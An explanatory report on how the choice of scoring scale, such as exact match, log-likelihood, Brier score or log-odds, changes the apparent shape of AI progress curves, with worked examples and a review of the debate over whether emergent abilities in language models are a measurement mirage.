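# How the choice of scoring scale shapes AI progress curves

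## What a scoring scale is and why it affects the shape of a trend

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that many AI models attempt under the same conditions. Each model gets a score, and readers plot the scores over time to judge whether progress is speeding up or stalling. The shape of the curve depends on both the models and the scoring scale, which is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. The same outputs can produce a curve that bends upwards under one rule and a curve that levels off under another, and both rules may be reasonable.

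### From an output to a point on a chart

An AI model attempts every task in the benchmark and produces an output for each. A scoring rule compares each output with the correct answer and gives it a number. The evaluator averages these numbers over all the tasks, and the average is the height of the point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, puts this in one line:

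Aₛ = E[m(Mₛ, x, y)]

Here Mₛ is the AI model at scale s, x is a task, y is its correct answer, m is the scoring rule, and E is the average over the tasks. Zhao includes the series of AI models, the choice of tasks and the scoring rule in the definition of the ability. Two charts labeled with the same benchmark but using different scoring rules therefore plot different quantities.

The point's horizontal position is usually the AI model's release date, its size (the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, inside it) or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). This position does not depend on m.

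The same output can get different scores on different scales. Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24, and a language model assigns a probability of 0.3 to 408, which is right, 0.6 to 418 and 0.1 to 398. It outputs the most likely answer, 418. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so 418 scores 0. Percent correct is the average exact-match score over all the tasks, times 100. Partial credit rises with the share of the answer that is right. Marking digit by digit, for example, would give 418 a score of two thirds, because two of its three digits are right.

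Other rules use the probabilities that the AI model gave to the possible answers. Log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, here ln 0.3 = −1.20, and a perfect score is 0. If an answer has several tokens (the word-sized or smaller pieces in which language models produce text), its log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms for each token. The Brier score is the squared distance between the AI model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others), here 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.86, and lower is better. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p can be one probability or a share of tasks solved. A p of 0.3 gives −0.85 and a p of 0.5 gives 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

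A slightly better AI model might assign a probability of 0.4 to 408, 0.5 to 418 and 0.1 to 398. It still outputs 418, so exact match stays at 0 and partial credit at two thirds, but the log-likelihood improves to −0.92 and the Brier score to 0.62. Only someone using log-likelihood or the Brier score would report progress on this task.

Changing the scale after averaging the task scores, for example from percent correct to log-odds, stretches the chart but doesn't change the ranking of AI models. Changing how each task is scored, before averaging, can change the ranking too. Suppose one model gets 60% of the way through each of two tasks, while a second completes one task and gets nowhere on the other. The first leads 60% to 50% under partial credit but trails 0% to 50% under exact match.

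### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual terms for describing what conclusions a set of numbers can support come from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years, without agreeing, over whether human sensations such as loudness could be measured. Stevens thought the committee's real disagreement was about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed to count any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as some kind of measurement, and to classify scales by how far the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

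On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores has meaning. Stevens's example is mineral hardness, where harder minerals get higher numbers and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Replacing one such set of numbers with another is a monotone transform. It keeps the order of the scores but can change the distances between them.

On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The standard example is temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The steps from 10 to 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. An interval scale can be converted only by changing its unit and its zero point (x′ = ax + b). Moving the zero point changes the ratios between values. A series that runs 10, 20, 40 °C seems to double at each step, but in Fahrenheit it runs 50, 68, 104, which is a rise of 36% and then of 53%. Ratios are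 meaningful only if the scale has a true zero, as the Kelvin scale does. Stevens calls this a ratio scale. Measured in kelvins, 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

Different claims about AI progress require different types of scale. Saying that one AI model beats another requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that this year's gain was larger than last year's requires an interval scale, because it compares two differences. "Exponential" and "ten times better" are claims about multiples, so they require a ratio scale. Lewis's central argument in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) is that most of the questions people bring to these charts are about speed and cannot be answered from order alone.

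As a count of tasks, a benchmark percentage is a ratio scale, since an AI model that solves 20% of the tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 10%. Lewis accepts this, and accepts that a run of 10%, 11%, 13% and 20% is an acceleration in the score, but he objects that hardly anyone cares about the count for its own sake. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4 out of 10, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better at maths. Lewis argues that people have to infer whatever the test measures from the score, and then infer the ability they actually care about from that. If either inference is imprecise, the scores usually still put models in the right order, but the distances between scores no longer reflect the differences in ability.

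The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* illustrates this with FrontierMath, which it describes as a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. This could happen because a new training method made the AI model much better at mathematics in general, or because the model picked up one missing skill that 60 similar problems depended on. The percentage is the same in both cases, so only looking at the individual problems would show which happened. The designer's choice of tasks also affects the trend, because a benchmark with many tasks of about the same difficulty will show a steep rise when AI models reach that level, whatever their underlying pace of improvement.

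By Stevens's practical test, a scale is not an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after its values are squared or cubed. Squaring or cubing the percentages on a leaderboard doesn't change how it ranks AI models, so if ranking is its only purpose, the percentages are ordinal. Stevens's later classification, as reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, also lists raw scores as ordinal, along with street numbers.

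Statisticians have never fully accepted the rules that Stevens drew from his classification. He held that means strictly require an interval scale, because a case at the mean stays at the mean only under a linear change, whereas a case at the median stays at the median under every monotone transform. Benchmark scores are means of task scores, which is why the leaders could swap in the two-task example above. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that the typology fails to account for both the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, reports the main objection, which is that statistical procedures require assumptions about how numbers are distributed but none about where they came from, so it is permissible to average any numbers. Stevens himself conceded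 that means of ordinal data often lead to useful results.

Hand approaches the dispute with a distinction that is useful for AI curves, between measurement that represents real relations among objects and measurement that aims only to predict. A straight line through past scores can forecast next year's score well even if the units don't match anything in the AI models. But if someone takes the straightness of the line as a fact about the models, the distances between scores have to represent something real in them. So Stevens's critics are probably right that no rule forbids fitting a trend to percentages, but that does little to support a claim that capability itself is accelerating.

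### One series on three scales

The slope of a progress curve between two neighbouring points is the change in score divided by the change along the horizontal axis. The curve accelerates when the slope rises from one step to the next, and it plateaus when the slope falls towards zero. A discontinuity is a jump between neighbouring points that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend. AI models are released one at a time, so there is always some gap between points, and "much larger" must be defined, for example relative to the usual gain in a year.

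Five imaginary AI models, released one a year, have log-odds of success on a benchmark of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. The table gives the same results as percentages and as odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one).

| Year | Log-odds | Gain | Percent correct | Gain (points) | Odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | – | 4.7% | – | 0.05 | – |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 18.2% | 13.5 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
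| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 31.8 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 31.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 95.3% | 13.5 | 20.1 | 15.6 |

The series is a straight line in log-odds, with neither acceleration nor plateau. It is an S-curve in percent correct. The yearly gain more than doubles between the second year and the third, holds for a year, and then drops back, so an observer would report acceleration in year 3 and suspect a plateau in year 5. The series is an exponential in odds, with each AI model having about 4.5 times the odds of the one before, and the final year's gain is more than three times all the earlier gains together. An exponential accelerates throughout by the definition above, since its slope keeps rising, even though its percentage growth rate is constant. Much confusion over whether AI "is accelerating" arises because some people mean the slope and others mean the growth rate.

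Each column in the table can be calculated from the one next to it, so more data from the benchmark could not show that one column is correct and the others wrong. The intended use of the AI model could favour one, however. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, where nearly all the value may lie in the last fractions of a percent because anything less reliable is useless. In that case, the odds come closer to measuring what matters. Lewis's other example is scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all may be transformative and a higher success rate only a bonus. The first few percent would then count for more than everything after them.

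These three columns show only a few of the possibilities. For any five rising scores and any other five rising numbers, some monotone (order-preserving) transform maps the first list onto the second. Plotting the second list against the first and joining the points with straight lines gives one such transform. A monotone change of scale can therefore turn a steady climb into an acceleration, a plateau or a sudden leap, but it cannot turn a rise into a fall.

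A pass mark is a cruder way to produce a jump. Suppose the evaluator counts an AI model as able to do the job only if it gets more than 60% correct. The five results become 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, a jump in year 4, even though the log-odds rose by equal steps. Zhao gives the general form, in which a hidden score grows smoothly as a·log(s) + b, but the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 when that score crosses a threshold. Unlike a monotone transform, a pass mark also destroys information, because it gives the first three AI models the same score. The dispute over emergent abilities, which larger AI models have and smaller ones lack, is largely about how often scoring has produced jumps like this in published results.

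The choice of horizontal axis can also change a curve's shape. Suppose that training compute grows tenfold with each of the five AI models, from 1 unit to 10,000. On a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, the log-odds form a straight line, just as they do against the date. On an ordinary axis, the line flattens into a plateau, because the first gain of 1.5 takes 9 additional units of compute, the next takes 90, then 900, then 9,000. The slope of the percentages also falls at every step on this axis, so their early acceleration disappears. Both axes are legitimate, since compute has a true zero and Stevens allows logarithms on a ratio scale. The logarithmic axis suits someone who wants to know how much another tenfold increase would raise the score, while the ordinary axis suits someone concerned with the cost of each additional unit.

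Real charts differ in the same way as the columns of the table. Lewis opens with two popular charts of recent progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single ability score fitted to many benchmarks, rises in nearly a straight line, while the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete, curves upwards. He argues that they are essentially the same chart with different vertical axes. If he is right, neither shape alone shows how fast AI is improving. Any reported acceleration, plateau or jump may come from the choice of scale rather than from the AI models.

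## Exact match on long answers and the claim that emergence is a mirage

Exact match on a long answer works much like a pass mark, because a single wrong token makes the whole answer count as wrong. An AI model can improve a great deal before its score rises above zero. Researchers have argued since 2023 over whether this explains the sudden gains that earlier work reported in large language models.

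### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller AI models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart of score against training compute, the score stays at guessing level up to some point and then climbs well above it. They collected dozens of such abilities from several families of language models. Many appeared with few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few worked examples and the AI model gets no further training.

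One of their curves shows performance on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, using tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA both score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then rises sharply at 2×10²² operations (13 billion parameters) and LaMDA's at 10²³ (68 billion). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives GPT-3's results for three-digit addition alone. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%.

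A second curve shows why this made people worry about forecasts. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above guessing at 540 billion parameters without that change. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that harmful abilities might also appear in a large model after being absent from every smaller model its developer had tested.

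Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match on long answers could make many small, compounding gains look like emergence. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, the negative log-likelihood, which falls as an AI model improves. The loss was already falling among small models whose scores on the usual metrics were flat. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had earlier reported a smooth fall in the loss on correct arithmetic answers. Wei and colleagues thought the scoring scale was at best a partial explanation for emergence, because many of their examples were classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers to credit.

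### From one token to a whole answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the warning into a formula and tested it. They start from a common finding about language models, which is that the average loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the model's size. Suppose this also holds for the tokens of the answers in some task:

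loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α < 0

Here N is the number of parameters and c is the size at which the loss equals 1. Since α is negative, a larger N means a lower loss. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration and say that their argument does not depend on it.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct token, so the chance of getting one token right is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

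Now suppose that the answer has L tokens, that exact match requires all of them, and that success on one token is independent of success on the others. The chances then multiply:

exact match ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

For comparison they use token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. It is a form of partial credit in which lower is better. If the AI model writes answers of the right length, only replacements count, and the expected number is

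token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p(N))

The table shows what the two rules do to the same per-token success.

| Per-token success | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

When an AI model's per-token accuracy goes from 0.50 to 0.80, it makes six fewer errors in every 20 tokens, but its exact-match score on 20-token answers rises only to 1%. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and raises the score by 70 percentage points. An evaluator who saw only the exact-match column would think nearly all the progress happened in the last three rows.

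Exact match scores a single answer as either 0 or 1, but the expected score over many answers is p^L, a smooth function of p. Schaeffer and colleagues call exact match nonlinear and reserve "discontinuous" for rules such as multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the AI model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. Accounts of their argument sometimes describe exact match as discontinuous too. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lists it among "non-smooth" metrics, where jumps would be unsurprising.

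### Three tests on real outputs

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the formula on arithmetic, using the four sizes of GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT then publicly available from OpenAI (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The models multiplied two two-digit numbers and added two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar flat stretch and sharp rise as model size increased. Token edit distance showed steady improvement on the same outputs. The researchers also generated more test questions, since a small test set can make a very low score look like zero, and found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. As the formula predicts, exact match fell roughly geometrically with answer length, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

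Because this test keeps the outputs fixed, any difference between the curves must come from the scoring. But it includes only four models, and the two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, so the curves could look smooth even if performance changed abruptly between those two sizes.

The second test covered BIG-Bench as a whole. If emergence belongs to a task and a family of AI models, the researchers reasoned, it should appear under every reasonable metric. They searched for it with an emergence score that the BIG-Bench developers had defined:

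emergence score = s · (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

Here yᵢ is the performance of the i-th AI model in order of size, and s is +1 if the highest performance comes from a larger model than the lowest, and −1 if it comes from a smaller one. The score divides the total rise by the size of a typical step. Five models that score 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 get an emergence score of 4. Five that score 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5 get 50, because nearly all of the same total rise comes in one step. Changing the unit or zero point of y doesn't change the emergence score, but other monotone transforms, such as taking log-odds, can. The emergence score therefore measures suddenness on whatever scale the evaluator has chosen.

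At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks showed possible emergence. The score can only suggest emergence, so the researchers also used a list of cases that Wei had annotated by hand. Those cases involved 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92% of the cases used either multiple-choice grade or exact match. That percentage would be more informative with a count of how often BIG-Bench tasks use each metric, because if most tasks use these two, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

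Rescoring LaMDA's published outputs avoids this difficulty. When the researchers used the Brier score to rescore outputs on tasks where LaMDA had shown emergence under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared. They also suggested that some of the reported cases may have arisen by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations in which to find a jump. The paper's own figure, about a million, looks like a slip.

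For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergence in computer vision, where nobody had reported any. Researchers in that field don't usually score by such harsh rules, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research. The team trained increasingly large, though still small, networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they instead counted only the photographs reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, the curve stayed flat and then jumped. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to get every image in a set right. These experiments prove that the choice of score can produce a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose this way.

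Schaeffer and colleagues later became more cautious about their claim. In their May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they wrote "possibly responsible for some".

### Why a longer answer does not make the curve steeper

On the usual chart, with size on a logarithmic axis, the exponent L does not make the curve sharp, though it is natural to read the formula that way. The derivation below starts from the formula and is this report's own, not part of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument.

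Write a for |α|, so that the loss is (N/c)^(−a). The factor L can then go inside the bracket:

L(N/c)^(−a) = (N/(c·L^(1/a)))^(−a)

The right-hand side is the loss formula with c replaced by c·L^(1/a). An answer of L tokens therefore has the same curve as an answer of one token, except that every point on it requires an AI model L^(1/a) times as large. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve right by log₁₀(L)/a decades (factors of ten) without changing its shape. On a linear axis, a longer answer makes the rise more gradual, because the same proportional increase in size adds more parameters when the model is larger.

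The width of the rise follows in two steps. Exact match is 10% when L(N/c)^(−a) equals −ln 0.1 = 2.303, and 90% when it equals −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The loss must therefore fall by a factor of 21.9 between those two scores, and the size must grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/a). In decades,

width of the rise from 10% to 90% = log₁₀(21.9)/a ≈ 1.34/|α|

L has dropped out, so only the exponent of the loss determines how steep the curve is.

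| Exponent \|α\| | Fall in loss for a tenfold larger model | Decades from 10% to 90% | Growth in size from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 13.4 | 25 trillion-fold |
| 0.3 | 50% | 4.5 | 29,000-fold |
| 0.93 | 88% | 1.4 | 28-fold |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.45 | 2.8-fold |

The loss on general text usually falls slowly, with an exponent closer to the one in the first row than the one in the third. If the loss on an answer fell at that pace, its exact-match score would never jump visibly, however long the answer was. The score would stay near zero for every model anyone could build, or rise slowly over many generations of models. A sharp rise requires the loss on the task itself to fall much faster.

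GPT-3's arithmetic scores, for example, were 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, which implies an exponent of about 0.93. A curve through those two points gives 0.6% at 6 billion, which agrees with the reported figure of under 1%, and about 41% at 40 billion, a size at which there was no GPT-3 model. Three rough data points cannot confirm a formula, but they fit a smooth curve. The apparent jump could be a steep climb with no model in the middle of it. Improvement on this curve is still fast, since a tenfold larger model would have cut the loss on these sums by nearly nine-tenths.

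Loss falls faster on addition than on general text partly because a sum has one correct answer, so its loss can reach zero. Some loss on general text remains at any model size because nobody can predict the next word of a novel with certainty. This difference doesn't explain an exponent as high as 0.93, or why the loss falls at one model size for addition and at another for a different task.

Even if exact match does not steepen the curve, the rescored GPT-3 outputs can look much smoother because the two scores rise at different model sizes. In the formula, per-token success follows the same S-shaped curve as exact match, but shifted toward smaller models. While exact match on a 20-token answer climbs from 10% to 90%, per-token success goes from 89% to 99.5%. A chart covering those sizes shows most of the rise in exact match but only the final levelling-off in per-token success. The steep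 part of the partial-credit curve occurs at smaller sizes, so it is visible only if the chart includes them. The formula also fails at very small sizes, where a model that guesses digits still gets a tenth of them right.

The slides for ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a Stanford discussion of the paper, illustrate the same point without stating it. They give the curve as exp(−Ae^(−αx)), where x is the logarithm of the size and α is now positive, and show that it can be nearly vertical when A is 10,000 and α is 10. The steepness comes from α, because A, which includes the answer's length, only moves the curve sideways. If x is a natural logarithm, an α of 10 means that the loss falls as the tenth power of size, so making a model 36% larger would raise its accuracy from 10% to 90%. GPT-3's arithmetic improved far more slowly with size.

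The mirage argument explains why exact-match scores rise late and why no improvement is visible beforehand, but not why loss falls so much faster on some tasks than on text in general.

### When token errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent and that their assumption of a constant error rate is false. They defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the published curves, and they admit that one step in their appendix is a mathematically loose approximation.

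An exact-match score depends on how errors are spread across answers. If 20-token answers have an average per-token success of 0.90, they contain two wrong tokens on average. With independent errors, the exact-match score would be 12%. If every answer contained exactly two wrong tokens, it would be 0. If a tenth of the answers were wrong in every token and the rest were fully right, it would be 90%. The average number of wrong tokens is the same in all three cases, so an evaluator cannot work out from a partial-credit score alone how many answers are fully right.

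Exact match on real benchmarks probably falls between 12% and 90%, because errors cluster in the harder questions. If half the questions have a per-token success of 0.99 and half have 0.81, the average is still 0.90, but exact match is 42%. Exact match also rises at a different model size for each difficulty level, so averaging over the levels spreads the rise over a wider range of sizes. Uneven difficulty therefore makes it harder to explain a sharp jump in a whole benchmark's average with the formula.

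GPT-3's results also show that longer problems can be harder per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest version scored 94.2% on three-digit subtraction but only 25–26% on four-digit addition and subtraction. If per-token success had stayed the same, even an answer with twice as many tokens would have scored 0.942² = 89%. The paper notes that the model often failed to carry a 1, and longer sums offer more chances to do so. Schaeffer and colleagues found the geometric decline by comparing answers of different lengths within one kind of problem. Across kinds of problem, p changes along with L, which the formula doesn't account for.

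The same multiplication applies to chains of reasoning, and to agents on long tasks, if each step must succeed. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 AI models on Korean problems that take several steps. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2×10²⁵ training operations and then rose sharply. The paper attributes this pattern to errors accumulating from step to step. In one group of problems, the last step is a simple division, which few people would call an emergent ability. By the derivation above, accumulation explains the long flat stretch better than the sudden rise. The rise falls between two AI models from different developers, Exaone 3.5 and Qwen 2.5, so differences in training data and methods may also have contributed to it.

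### When only the whole answer is useful

Replying to his critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly on other metrics but denies that this makes emergence unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would do little to show whether the chatbot can add. The reading group's slides add that many abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probabilities.

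This objection holds for usefulness. As with the autopilot in Lewis's essay, the appropriate scale depends on the purpose, and for arithmetic, passwords or bank transfers it is close to exact match. A user of GPT-3 in 2020 would have found the 13-billion-parameter version useless for three-digit sums and the 175-billion-parameter version fairly good. But usefulness can jump even if the AI model changes gradually inside, and Schaeffer and colleagues were disputing the claim that the model's outputs change suddenly. They acknowledge that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgments of AI outputs have thresholds.

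*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) claims only that some of the emergent abilities reported by then appear to be mirages, not that such abilities are impossible in large language models. Outside researchers had no access to PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla at the time, so the paper could not include rescored outputs from those models. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps also occur in one-step predictions and on continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a case of emergence that persists under a continuous version of exact match.

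Wei also replies that a smooth substitute for exact match would be valuable if measurements on small AI models could be used to forecast a large model's exact-match score. He had seen no substantial evidence that they could, and his own team's loss curves had not made such forecasts possible. Forecasting with the formula p^L is hard because it requires a good estimate of the exponent for the particular task, and with 20 tokens a small error in p becomes a large error in p^L.

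*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) has since provided better evidence. It reports 130 training experiments at Apple, with AI models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tracks their accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The team fitted the curve −log Q = A/C^α to smaller training runs, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. This is the exact-match formula with compute in place of size and the length of the answer absorbed into A. They then used the curve to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems scored by exact match.

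Forecasting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy, the method Wei had asked about, worked less well. Across all the benchmarks, its average relative error was above 6%, compared with 2% for the direct method, because errors in the first stage grew in the second. So exact match can be predictable over a moderate range of compute. But Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, which were too noisy to fit, and they found extrapolation reliable only above a threshold of compute that differed between tasks. Their forecasts therefore rely on AI models whose scores have already started to rise, whereas the emergence claim was about predicting the rise from models whose scores had not.

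## Multiple-choice scoring and the loss of predictability

Predicting a rise in accuracy before it begins requires a score that already varies among AI models with near-chance accuracy. The log-likelihood of the right answer is such a score, and evaluators already have to compute it for many multiple-choice tests. But accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which this score leaves out.

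### One question, three models

A common way of giving a multiple-choice test to a language model doesn't require it to write anything. The evaluator attaches each option to the question in turn and computes the probability that the model would continue with exactly that text. The model could also continue in countless other ways, so the options' probabilities usually add up to less than 1. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, follow these numbers through the scoring. Schaeffer had also led the 2023 mirage paper. The chain has four quantities:

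log-likelihood of the right answer → its probability among all continuations → its probability among the listed options → accuracy

Suppose we ask three imaginary AI models which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. Each was trained with more compute than the last, and they give these probabilities.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (right) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Oxygen | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
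| Nitrogen | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All other text | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | −3.22 | −2.53 | −1.83 |
| Right answer's share among the options | 33% | 25% | 55% |
| Brier score over the options | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right answer's log-likelihood rises by 0.69 at each step. Between the small model and the medium one, the right answer's probability doubles, but the probability of oxygen quadruples. Accuracy therefore stays at 0, and both the right answer's share and the Brier score get worse. Real models could easily do this, because a model that has learned the topic of photosynthesis may well raise the probability of every related word before it can tell which gas plants take in and which they release. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to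 rise together with compute. But among questions with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude.

Turning the log-likelihood into a probability is a monotone transform and loses nothing, since anyone can take the logarithm again.

Information disappears when the evaluator divides by the total probability of the listed options, which is called renormalising:

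share = p(right answer) / sum of p(option) over all listed options

Renormalising removes the total (0.12, 0.32 and 0.29 in the table), which measures how likely the model was to give any of the listed answers. It also brings in the probabilities of the three wrong options, which can't be calculated from the log-likelihood of the right one. A probability of 0.08 becomes a share of 25% here, but would have become 47% if oxygen had stayed at 0.05. Renormalising is therefore not a monotone transform of the right answer's probability and can reverse the order of two models, as it does with the small and medium ones.

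Accuracy then depends only on whether the correct option has the largest share. With four options, it always does if its share is above 50% and never does if its share is below 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. A correct option with 40% is the largest if each wrong option has 20%, but not if one of them has the whole 60%.

### How far the correlations fall

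To measure the loss of predictability, Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of language models. The largest were Pythia, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and Cerebras-GPT, with seven sizes up to 13 billion. For most families, they also tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. They tested the models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (questions from 57 subjects). For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in each family. A rank correlation of 1 means that the score rises whenever compute does, and a correlation of 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

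On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-likelihood. Converting the log-likelihoods to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged because the conversion preserves order. After the probabilities were renormalised over the answer options, only 40% of the questions were above 0.75. Scoring by accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns, and the scores kept the same ordering in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

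The 2023 mirage paper had used the Brier score to remove jumps from published curves, but here it did not restore the lost correlation. The evaluator calculates it from the renormalised shares, after the correlation has already been lost. A score can therefore vary smoothly with the model's probabilities and still be hard to predict from compute.

Part of the final drop, from shares to accuracy, would occur even if larger models never did worse than smaller ones. Suppose only the largest of ten models gets a question right. Accuracy on that question never falls as compute grows, but its Spearman rank correlation with compute is only 0.52 because the other nine models tie at 0. Ties can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, since shares rarely tie, so that fall is better evidence that the wrong options matter.

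### Forecasting in two steps

Developers usually want to forecast the average over a whole benchmark, which may be easier than forecasting single questions. Many use a two-step method. They fit one curve from training compute to the loss on the right answers (the negative log-likelihood), and another from that loss to accuracy. The accuracy curve is usually a sigmoid, or S-curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

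Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the height of the rise above b, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k is the steepness of the rise.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a well-known early use of this method. The team trained small models with up to 10²² operations and fitted a line from compute to the normalised loss on the right answers. To fit the sigmoid from loss to accuracy, they added models from the older Llama 2 family, which had used more compute. Their forecast of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3's accuracy on ARC Challenge was only slightly too low, even though that model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. This is impressive, but most of the extrapolation was in the loss, because the Llama 2 models had already provided accuracies from further along the sigmoid.

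The likelihood of the right answer is a poor predictor of accuracy on a single question. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over questions doesn't cancel out shifts in probability among the wrong options, because a shift matters only where a wrong option is close enough to compete with the right one. Yet Krajewski and colleagues, who trained all their models by one recipe, found that sigmoids relating log-probability, loss or Brier score to benchmark accuracy generally had an R² above 0.95, meaning that they accounted for over 95% of the variation. Both can be true if models trained in the same way shift probability among the wrong options in a similar way. The sigmoid would then fit well without modelling those shifts, but it might fail when the recipe changes.

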